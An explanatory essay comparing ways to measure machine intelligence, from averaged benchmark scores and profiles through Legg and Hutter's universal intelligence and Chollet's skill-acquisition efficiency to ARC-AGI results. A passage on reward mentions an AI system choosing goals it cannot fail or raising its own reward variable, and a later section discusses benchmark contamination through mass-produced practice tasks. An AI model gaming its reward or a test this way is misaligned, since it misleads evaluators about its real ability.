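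As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where versions of it scored about 10% and 18%. He makes a similar comparison for GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because it involves only two models and there's no reason a given percentage should mean the same thing on different tests. But he has a good underlying objection, which is that an average can't show that an essential ability is missing. A stricter rule at least draws attention to the gap. Fourati concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting averages alongside measures of balance.

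### Keeping the measures apart

A *profile* reports the separate measurements side by side, which avoids these choices and keeps information that an average loses. Reynolds discusses an experiment that measured how models' benchmark scores changed when irrelevant text was added to the questions. Scores on individual questions typically moved by almost 7 percentage points, but the median change in a model's average score on a benchmark was 0.7 points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A profile with one score per subject could also hide such changes, so keeping the three measures separate doesn't entirely solve the problem.

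*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) takes a thermodynamic perspective and separates capability from efficiency. Capability is an agent's average probability of success over a stated distribution of environments. Efficiency is how much useful information the agent acquires per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful if it helps the agent predict or control whatever matters for its goal.

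Djordjevic illustrates this with three simple agents. In each training episode they observe two bits, and only one of them determines the right action.

| Agent | Training accuracy | Capability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0625 |
| Memorises every case | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.0417 |
| Memorises the irrelevant bit | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0 |

The example shows why training accuracy isn't enough, since the first two agents tie on it. But it doesn't show that capability and efficiency must be scored separately, because the agent that learns the rule is best on both, so any sensible merged score would rank it first.

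A better reason to separate them is that a fully trained agent may have stopped learning. Its current efficiency is then zero, as Djordjevic notes, even if it is highly capable. A geometric mean would give such an agent an overall score of zero. In an arithmetic mean, real computers' efficiency scores would be too small to make any difference, because the example measures efficiency relative to the physical minimum energy for erasing information, and real computers use vastly more than that.

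The "adaptivity profile" in Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* has five components: how few settings people have to choose, and how well the system transfers to new tasks, notices that conditions have changed, reconfigures itself in response, and performs. One system counts as more adaptive than another only if it dominates on these five components. Kriuk expects that usually neither system will dominate, in which case the evaluator should state which components favour which system.

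A profile that reports the components separately shows disagreement that a single number would hide, but each component is also a summary. For example, noticing a change is measured by the share of real changes detected, the number of false alarms and the delay before responding. Comparing two systems on that component requires merging those three measurements or breaking the profile down further.

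The main objection to profiles is that decisions often require a ranking. A hospital with money for one system has to choose between X and Y, and a competition such as ARC-AGI-3 needs a winner. Choosing X is consistent with a weighted arithmetic mean only if generalisation has at most about 43% of the weight. Refusing to state the weights doesn't remove the trade-off, and makes the choice harder for others to question.

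This objection shows that someone must eventually merge the measurements, but not that the researcher who made them should do it once for everyone. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) keeps a profile for each AI system and merges it separately for each kind of work, using a weighted geometric mean with weights from a questionnaire about what the work requires. Under that rule, X would score higher than Y (0.77 to 0.60) for a job where generalisation has 10% of the weight, but lower (0.42 to 0.60) for one where it has 50%.

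## Universal intelligence: expected reward summed over all computable environments

Universal intelligence merges an agent's results from different environments by adding them up, with weights that depend on how long a description each environment needs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it for an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning every environment a program could simulate. These environments can involve chance, such as coin tosses, because the program only has to calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics falls outside this class.

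### The formula term by term

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The total reward in any environment is capped at 1, however long the interaction lasts. Legg and Hutter considered discounting later rewards instead, but an agent that discounts by 5% per step looks only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead. The cap removes the need to choose a single discount rate, because each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

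K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, but a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will reproduce them.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has 1/1,048,576, which is 1,024 times smaller. However, there can be many more environments with 20-bit descriptions, so they may still matter as a group.

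The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. This weighting rewards agents that make the simpler guess.

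Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment can respond in thousands of intricate ways and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does.

The three invented agents show how much the weights matter. Suppose each environment ends after 200 trials and gives a reward of 1/200 of the agent's score on each trial, so that V equals the average score. If we ignore all other environments and rescale the weights to add up to 1, we get the following results.

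| Description lengths of environments 1, 2 and 3 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11 and 12 bits | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 10, 12 and 14 bits | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 10, 20 and 30 bits | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Each agent comes first in one row. When the environments' descriptions differ in length by ten bits, the simplest environment accounts for almost all of the score, so C comes first despite failing in the other two.

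### Speed, quality and range inside the sum

A slow learner loses reward while it learns, so speed affects V. Final performance also affects V if the environment still has reward left to give. Range affects V because V is a sum over environments, so an agent has to do well in many of them to score highly.

How much speed counts relative to final quality depends on when each environment gives its rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go up or down, and in step k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one. If an agent takes ten steps to discover this rule, less than a thousandth of the total reward remains, so its final performance hardly affects its score. In an environment that gives no reward for the first thousand steps, learning slowly might not lower the agent's score at all.

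Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that a few lucky actions at the start of a simple environment may add more to an agent's score than good decisions in a very difficult one.

Total reward does not show how fast an agent learns or how well it finally performs. In an environment that weights 134 trials equally, A and B both earn about 0.655, although A learns five times as fast and B ends up far better. An agent that performed at 0.655 from the first trial and never learned would earn the same. Like any average, the sum also does not show how an agent's successes are distributed across environments.

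Legg and Hutter accept that the measure doesn't distinguish learning from prior knowledge. If a gigantic lookup table succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would count it as highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some lookup tables would come very close to the maximum. If rewards after a certain step carry little enough weight, the table only needs to store what the best agent would do up to that step.

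The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which action tends to bring the most reward after each observation would score higher. Remembering its previous actions would raise its score, and planning two steps ahead would raise it again. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, which is theoretical. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program could carry out the calculation. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

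*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as a hypothetical measure of advanced AI, with AIXI at the upper end. It treats intelligence as a continuum, which makes an exact cutoff score for superintelligence unnecessary.

### Estimating a sum that nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure we had found the shortest program for an environment, we would have to rule out all shorter ones, and some of those run for so long that we can't tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though they can check for only some regularities in practice.

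Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid calculating K by generating environments at random:

1. Write a random program in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. Longer programs are less likely to come up, which takes care of the weighting.
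2. Discard the program if it is pointless or needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action.
3. Let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of steps and record the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100.
4. Run the program again with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages 0.
5. Average the results over many programs, typically 10,000.

Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Those with fewer than five produced dull environments, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of the programs with about 30.

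With 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked as expected. Random behaviour scored 0. Above it came a program that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning in increasing order of sophistication, and finally MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs every learning agent scored lower. The order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which lost its lead because it learns slowly. Like agent B, it ranks differently depending on the horizon. In the original formula the environments set the horizon, but here the testers have to choose it.

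The test therefore works, at least for simple programs, but it estimates a modified measure with a fixed horizon and no slow environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests another modification, weighting environments by a "Speed Prior" that also accounts for a program's running time. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls the original measure practically uncomputable and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This sum is much easier to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and justify their weights, which Legg and Hutter's formula was meant to avoid.

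### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, so the formula requires a *reference machine*, which is roughly a choice of programming language. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, since any universal machine can run a translator for any other. Because the weights are powers of two, a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, even when K is in the millions and 20 bits is a tiny fraction of it.

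Hibbard shows how to rig a machine so that any chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2. The one-digit program "1" produces that environment. Every program that starts with between one and ten zeros followed by a 1 runs forever without producing anything. A program that starts with eleven zeros runs the ordinary program that follows them. All the other environments together then have a weight of less than 0.001, so an agent's universal intelligence is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001. If the chosen environment is environment 1, agent C scores higher than A and B.

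Leike and Hutter prove stronger results. They use explicit discounting and a slightly broader class of environments, but scores still lie between 0 and 1. Each reference machine gives every environment some positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. For any number ε above 0, however small:

- Whatever weights the test uses, a version of AIXI that plans with certain other weights scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
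- For any version of AIXI, some weights give it a score of at most ε, although the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent, some weights give it a score within ε of the highest possible.

The second result relies on a trap. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after every "Yes", but will be shot for saying "Yes" in the thirteenth round. Saying "Yes" is still the intelligent choice, since nothing in the player's experience hints at the danger. Leike and Hutter's trap works on the first action. An agent that starts with AIXI's action earns nothing forever, and an agent that starts with any other action earns the maximum forever. If this environment gets 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The weights are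 still valid, because every other environment keeps a share of the remaining 1%.

The third result uses a more general trap, which can be built around any agent, such as one that does nothing. The environment behaves normally as long as whichever agent is being tested copies that agent, but it gives no further reward after the first deviation. If this environment has about 99% of the weight, deviating can earn at most about 0.01 in expectation, so copying is the best strategy as long as its expected reward is higher than that. AIXI would also copy the agent if it planned with these weights, which explains the first result.

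Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because an agent that never tries an action gets no evidence about where it would have led. A program that only predicts what comes next finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, so bad starting weights lead to only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

Comparing agents by dominance doesn't fix the measure either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, because some environment always gives the weaker-looking agent more reward than the other.

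One could exclude rigged machines by allowing only simple, natural ones, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One option is to require that programs translate between the chosen machine and a standard one with few extra bits, but then the standard machine needs justifying. The requirement might not exclude much anyway, since for the 0.01 threshold in the example, ordinary programs need fewer than ten extra bits to run on the rigged machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The AIQ results give this some support, since changing the number of available symbols or swapping the order of rewards and observations didn't alter the overall pattern, but those are small changes to a single machine.

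These results show that a universal intelligence score has no meaning until we know which machine was used. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that every machine gives absurd rankings. The weights express an assumption about which environments matter, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any useful measure must make such an assumption.

Even on an ordinary machine, the preference for simple environments is open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Hibbard argues persuasively that preferring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but that here they are the questions, and longer ones are harder. He concedes that the weights must eventually shrink if there are infinitely many environments,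 so he proposes limiting the length of the programs and writing them in an ordinary language with numerical operations, to make the environments more like the physical world. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) makes the more basic point that the sum, like any average of rewards, assumes that results from different environments are comparable.

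### Thinking time and Goertzel's variants

An agent could take a century over each action without lowering its universal intelligence, because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. Legg and Hutter intended this, since they regard efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is reasonable for a definition, but it makes the score a poor guide to how an agent would perform in a world that changes while it decides, which is one reason the anytime test limits the agent's time.

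The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed two variants that are closer to practical conditions. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, calls them pragmatic general intelligence and efficient pragmatic general intelligence. In the notation of *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the pragmatic version is essentially

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g, T)

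Here ν(μ) is the probability of meeting environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and T is a sensible period for judging success at the goal. For a household robot, ν would be higher for kitchens than for chessboards, and γ might give cooking twice the weight of cleaning. Making these assumptions explicit avoids the arbitrary choice of a machine, but the score applies only to the stated environments and goals.

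The efficient version divides the agent's success at each goal by the resources Q it used. An agent that earns 0.9 with 10 units of computing gets 0.09, and one that earns 0.3 with a single unit gets 0.3. Dividing by Q can reward low resource use far too much, since a thermostat that earned 0.1 with a thousandth of a unit would get 100. Q also combines time, memory and energy into one number, which requires deciding how much weight to give each. The 2021 paper mentions treating low resource use as a separate objective alongside success, which seems better.

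Goertzel also measures *intellectual breadth* separately, as the entropy, or evenness, of an agent's success across environments and goals. If the three invented environments have equal weight and the agents use equal resources, breadth is 1.58 bits for A, 1.28 for B and 0.92 for C. A has the maximum possible breadth for three environments, but an agent that earned 0.01 in each would have the same breadth, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of success.

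### Reward or prediction

Universal intelligence treats reward as part of the environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that this is artificial, since a person's pain or pleasure arises inside the person. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward all the time.

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez argues that reward is the wrong thing to measure. Drinking beer and watching Netflix are rewarding but have little to do with intelligence, while brilliant people often pursue goals they are unlikely to achieve. Reward also depends on strength as well as intelligence. If two agents form the same good plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres but only one is strong enough to carry it out, only that one gets the reward. An AI system might also choose goals it can't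 fail to reach, or increase its reward variable directly.

The last objection doesn't affect the formal measure, because the environment determines the goals and provides the rewards. The rock is a bigger problem. In Legg and Hutter's framework an agent only sends signals, so we could treat its body as part of the environment. Both agents would then be equally intelligent, but we would have to test them with the same body, which is impossible with animals and people.

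Gamez instead measures how accurately an agent predicts its own future internal states, such as what its sensors will register. He compares the predicted probabilities p with the actual probabilities q using the *Hellinger distance*:

H = √(Σ(√p − √q)²) / √2

The distance H is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and the agent scores 1 − H for each prediction. If it gives two outcomes equal probability when one is certain, it scores about 0.46. Gamez adds up these scores and reduces the total if the predictions are simple enough to compress. He also reduces it when environments resemble each other, so that succeeding in two nearly identical mazes counts about as much as succeeding in one.

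Gamez calls the total *crystallised* intelligence and its rate of change over time *fluid* intelligence. Unlike universal intelligence, his measure separates what an agent can do now from how fast it is improving. He tested the measure on a simple program that explored mazes and learned what its sensors would detect after each move. The experiment shows that one can calculate both quantities while a small agent learns, but it didn't compare different kinds of agent.

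As with self-made rewards, an agent could get a high score on this measure in any environment by creating thousands of internal counters that go up by one at every step and predicting them all perfectly. Gamez acknowledges this and suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection to the environment. He also notes that random guesses earn some credit, and that someone has to decide which of a brain's or computer's many physical states count as predictions.

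*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also avoids specifying goals, by measuring the computational capacity that makes achieving them possible. This avoids the problem of choosing rewards, but provides no evidence that an agent can use its capacity. For example, an agent might predict exactly where each door in a maze leads and still never walk through the right one.

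## Skill-acquisition efficiency: correcting for what an agent already knew

Agent C scores 0.8 on every trial, and universal intelligence counts that score in full whether the agent learns very quickly or looks up stored answers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a measure of intelligence has to correct for what an agent knew before the test and how much practice it had. He calls the corrected quantity skill-acquisition efficiency.

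### How developers can buy skill

In a person, skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things in the same way.

This inference fails for machines because their developers can supply the knowledge themselves, so a machine can become skilful without much ability to learn. If an engineer solves an IQ test problem and writes the solution as a program, the engineer has shown intelligence, but according to Chollet the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. In the 1970s many researchers expected a chess champion to need general abilities such as planning and learning, because people use those abilities to play chess. Deep Blue won without them, and its methods carried over only to similar board games.

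Developers can also supply huge amounts of training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar stored one. More data doesn't improve the program's slight ability to generalise, but with unlimited practice it could master any video game, because every new situation would be close to a stored one. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

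Since developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by giving it more prior knowledge or more experience, a high score at that task is weak evidence of how well the system would learn another. Chollet concludes that a measure must account for prior knowledge, for experience, and for how far the test goes beyond both. Skilful programs may still be good learners, but we can't infer that from their skill.

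### The formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to the learning system and skill to the program it produces, which he calls the *skill program*. During training, the system responds to situations, receives feedback and revises its program. The evaluator then freezes the final program and tests it on new situations.

The intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

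where the sum runs over curricula C, and the terms are as follows:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks in the average.
- θ_T is the *skill threshold*, the level at which the evaluator counts task T as solved.
- ω_T is the value the evaluator places on solving it, which also has to make scores from different tasks comparable.
- A *curriculum* C is the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that get the system to the threshold, so a system that gets there half the time loses half its score.
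- GD is *generalisation difficulty*, P is prior knowledge and E is experience.

Chollet defines the last three using algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s|r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given r as input. If r is relevant to s, H(s|r) is smaller than H(s). He measures all three against Sol, the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold.

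Prior knowledge is the share of Sol that the system contains before training:

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol|S₀)) / H(Sol)

Here S₀ is the untrained system. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and someone who could consult S₀ would need only 500 bits to write it, P is 0.5. Irrelevant knowledge barely affects P, so adding a botany encyclopaedia to a chess program's memory would leave P almost the same.

Experience is the relevant new information that training supplies, added up over every step t:

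E = Σ [H(Sol|S_t) − H(Sol|S_t, data_t)] / H(Sol)

Each term measures how much a perfect learner could shorten what remains to be found out by using that step's data. Random noise adds nothing, and neither does repeating something the system has already absorbed. Slow learners have a higher E because a repeated fact counts each time until they absorb it. Suppose training keeps repeating one useful fact worth 100 of the 1,000 bits. A system that absorbs it the first time has an E of 0.1, while one that absorbs it only on the tenth repetition has an E of 1.0.

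Generalisation difficulty is the share of Sol that is still missing after we combine the untrained system with TrainSol, the shortest program that would have been optimal in training:

GD = H(Sol|TrainSol, S₀) / H(Sol)

Chollet describes GD as the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is the correct quantity for the argument.

He illustrates it with points on a line. In training, the system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". It is then tested on −0.1, which is "true". A very short program that answers "true" for anything above 0 fits the training data but fails the test. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, since −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. GD is above 0 because the simplest program that fits the training data is not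 enough to pass the test.

Legg and Hutter want to reward an agent that sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and answers 10, but Chollet's formula gives it almost no credit. The simplest rule for the first four numbers also gives the fifth, so generalisation difficulty (GD) is close to 0. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that was of no use in the past. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible up to that age would be badly educated. That is a fair point about tasks that change, but finding the simplest rule can be hard, and the formula gives no credit for it because GD is calculated with that rule (TrainSol) already given.

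### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose two systems reach the threshold on the same task with the same curriculum, and ω·θ equals 1. Both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.4 and experience of 0.3.

| | Prior knowledge | Experience | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 |
| Second system | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.4 = 1.0 |

A test of skill would rank the two systems equal, and so would a measure of how much experience each learned from. Chollet's formula rates the second as twice as intelligent because it started with much less prior knowledge. P and E don't have to add up to 1, since each system only has to find a solution that works, not the shortest one.

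In practice the two systems would probably have different GDs, because GD also depends on the untrained system. If the first system's extra knowledge covered half of what the simplest training program lacked, its GD would drop to 0.2 and its score to 0.25. Prior knowledge can therefore lower the score in two ways, by raising P and by making the task count as easier.

This second effect applies to agent C. If the threshold is 0.8, C already contains a solution, so its GD and its score are both about 0. This keeps C from getting credit for learning it didn't do in the test. That score is appropriate for a lookup table, but a gifted learner who had met the environment before would get the same one. To find out whether C can learn, we still need a task that is new to it.

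### Where speed, quality and generalisation fit

The formula accounts for speed through E, which measures information rather than trials, seconds or joules. An agent could therefore think for a year between trials without lowering its score. Chollet says that computation, time, energy and risk could be added for applications where they matter, but he considers information the most useful thing to measure for now.

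The measure accounts for quality only by whether an agent reaches a skill threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, agents A and B get the same credit for skill, even though B later climbs to 0.95. With a threshold of 0.75, A scores zero however quickly it reaches 0.7. Performance during training doesn't count either, because the evaluator tests only the final program. For example, a robot that broke a hundred plates while learning to wash up could get the same score as one that broke none.

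Chollet also gives a version without a fixed threshold, which scores each system at the highest skill it can reach, 0.7 for A and 0.95 for B. But he argues that we can't meaningfully compare the efficiency of systems that reach very different levels, so the threshold should be one they can all reach. For A and B, that threshold would be below 0.7, which would hide B's main advantage. He suggests asking separately about a system's maximum skill, scope, prior knowledge and efficiency, which in effect gives a profile of the system.

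The measure accounts for generalisation within each task through GD, and across tasks by averaging over the scope. The systems being compared must share a scope, or a specialist could win by being averaged only over its speciality. The average is an arithmetic mean of ratios with no upper limit, so a single task where the system needed hardly any information can dominate it.

The formula measures prior knowledge and experience as shares of the same solution, so it can add them without an arbitrary choice about how to weigh one against the other. The evaluator still has to choose the scope, the thresholds and the values.

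### Can anyone calculate it?

No program can calculate H in general, for the same reason that none can calculate the weights in universal intelligence. All three quantities also depend on the shortest solution, which nobody knows for a task such as driving a car. Chollet presents the formula as a guide to research and test design, and hopes for computable approximations. He suggests, for example, estimating a task's generalisation difficulty from how well many people do on it.

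The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar rough test for whether two environments in the interactive successor benchmark were different enough. If a single program solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the environments were probably too similar. The test is practical, but its results depend on how good the programmers are at writing short programs.

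The choice of programming language matters less here than in universal intelligence. For a 1,000-bit solution, a difference of 20 bits changes P and GD by only a few percentage points. Someone could still rig a language by building the solution into it.

### What does a model trained on the internet already know?

The formula is hardest to apply to large language models, because nobody can say how much of what they have read is relevant to a given task. Suppose a model reaches the threshold with a GD of 0.4 and an E of 0.3. Its prior knowledge could be anything from 0 to 0.6, since the share of the solution it started with can't overlap with the share that is still missing. Its score could therefore be anything from 1.33 down to 0.44.

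Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, using tests with an exact list of the knowledge assumed. Systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test. Taken literally, that rule would exclude every large language model from comparison with people. On a looser reading, only relevant knowledge matters. Most of the internet has nothing to do with puzzles about coloured grids, for example, but someone would have to find out which parts do.

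### Is good prior knowledge part of intelligence?

Correcting for prior knowledge might remove part of what we want to measure. Chollet stresses, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, that people learn efficiently because they are born with good assumptions about the world. He addresses this by distinguishing three kinds of things people are born with. Reflexes are too specific to matter. Strategies for learning, such as expecting causes to have effects, are intelligence itself, so a test shouldn't correct for them. A test does have to control for knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish.

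He admits that the boundary between strategy and knowledge is fluid. An inborn ability to navigate could count as either. The formula doesn't separate the two, because P includes anything in the untrained system that shortens the solution. A system with an excellent learning strategy could therefore lose points for it.

Whether to correct for prior knowledge depends on what we want to know. An employer who needs a task done next week should care about knowledge and learning ability together. Chollet separates them, and there is good reason to do so if we want to know how an agent would cope with situations its knowledge doesn't cover.

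### Why human tasks?

Chollet ties his test to tasks that matter to people, and explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people can run, swim and climb, so fitness is general in a sense, but no one is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

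He concludes that every measure needs a scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people are specialised but see this as a reason to stop using them as the benchmark. The formula works with any scope and any values, so it doesn't settle this dispute. Limiting the scope to human tasks is a decision about which test to build, and it makes the scores poor evidence about tasks that people can't do.

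### How ARC-AGI-1 and 2 tried to control prior knowledge

Chollet's paper introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to find the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if the answer is exactly right.

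The test doesn't measure P, E or GD. It tries to hold the first two roughly constant and keep the third high, so that the share of tasks solved reflects the ability to learn:

- For prior knowledge, the tasks assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which covers objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They avoid language and pictures of real things.
- For experience, each task comes with only a few examples, and people wrote most of the tasks by hand to make it hard to generate more.
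- For generalisation, every task follows a different rule, and a private set stays hidden from developers.

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not quantified the tasks' generalisation difficulty, that nobody knows exactly what people are born knowing, and that 1,000 tasks might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He also thought a better test would let the agent ask for examples and would count how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar by counting actions.

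ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complex. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared with about 30 on ARC-AGI-1. Each task was solved by at least two members of the general public, although *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average test-taker scored 60%.

### Evidence that models had absorbed the format

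*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt contained grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data.

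This isn't cheating by itself, since the public tasks exist for practice and the example doesn't show that the model had seen any private ones. The amount of practice is a bigger worry. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent new tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this for millions of tasks. The private tasks would then closely resemble ones the model had practised, so it would have little left to learn during the test. In Chollet's terms, P would rise and GD would fall, so the same score would reflect less intelligence.

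The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, believes that something like this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and 2. It can't tell whether it was deliberate, or how much it raised the scores. The colour example proves familiarity with the format but doesn't show how much it helped. The 2025 contest provides clearer evidence that developers can mass-produce practice tasks after all. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

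### Current scores

By early 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $7 per task, and reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $14. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the 2026 contest required entrants to solve 85% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks within a compute limit. Four teams succeeded. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%. Chen's system had never seen the tasks, and its score was far above the average human test-taker's.

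AI systems now have the skill that these tests require. Systems that start with much less prior knowledge help to judge how efficiently they acquired it. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle separately. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and no general pretraining. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden. AlexNot, which Case and Danger built for *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs with the help of hand-written pattern-matchers for Core Knowledge, so anyone can read its prior knowledge in its code.

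| System | Starting point | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Nothing but the puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | 4% |
| Vakde's model | Public puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No general pretraining | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written Core Knowledge | – | 13% |
| 76-million-parameter model (2026) | Trained from scratch | – | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Large-scale pretraining | over 96% | 85% |

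The scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. The large gap between the last row and the others fits Chollet's claim that prior knowledge increases skill, though Gemini also uses far more computation per task. The 36% that Faisal reports from the public leaderboard suggests that systems without general pretraining are improving quickly too. But "from scratch" only means that the model began with random parameters. It could still have been trained on very many synthetic puzzles, and we would need to know how many to estimate its efficiency.

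## ARC-AGI-3: a working score that joins speed, completion and range

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 can't measure how much experience an agent needs, because every test-taker gets the same few examples. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, requires the agent to gather its own experience. It consists of games without instructions, and an agent scores higher if it wins them in fewer moves. The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), combines speed, completion and range into one percentage.

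### The games

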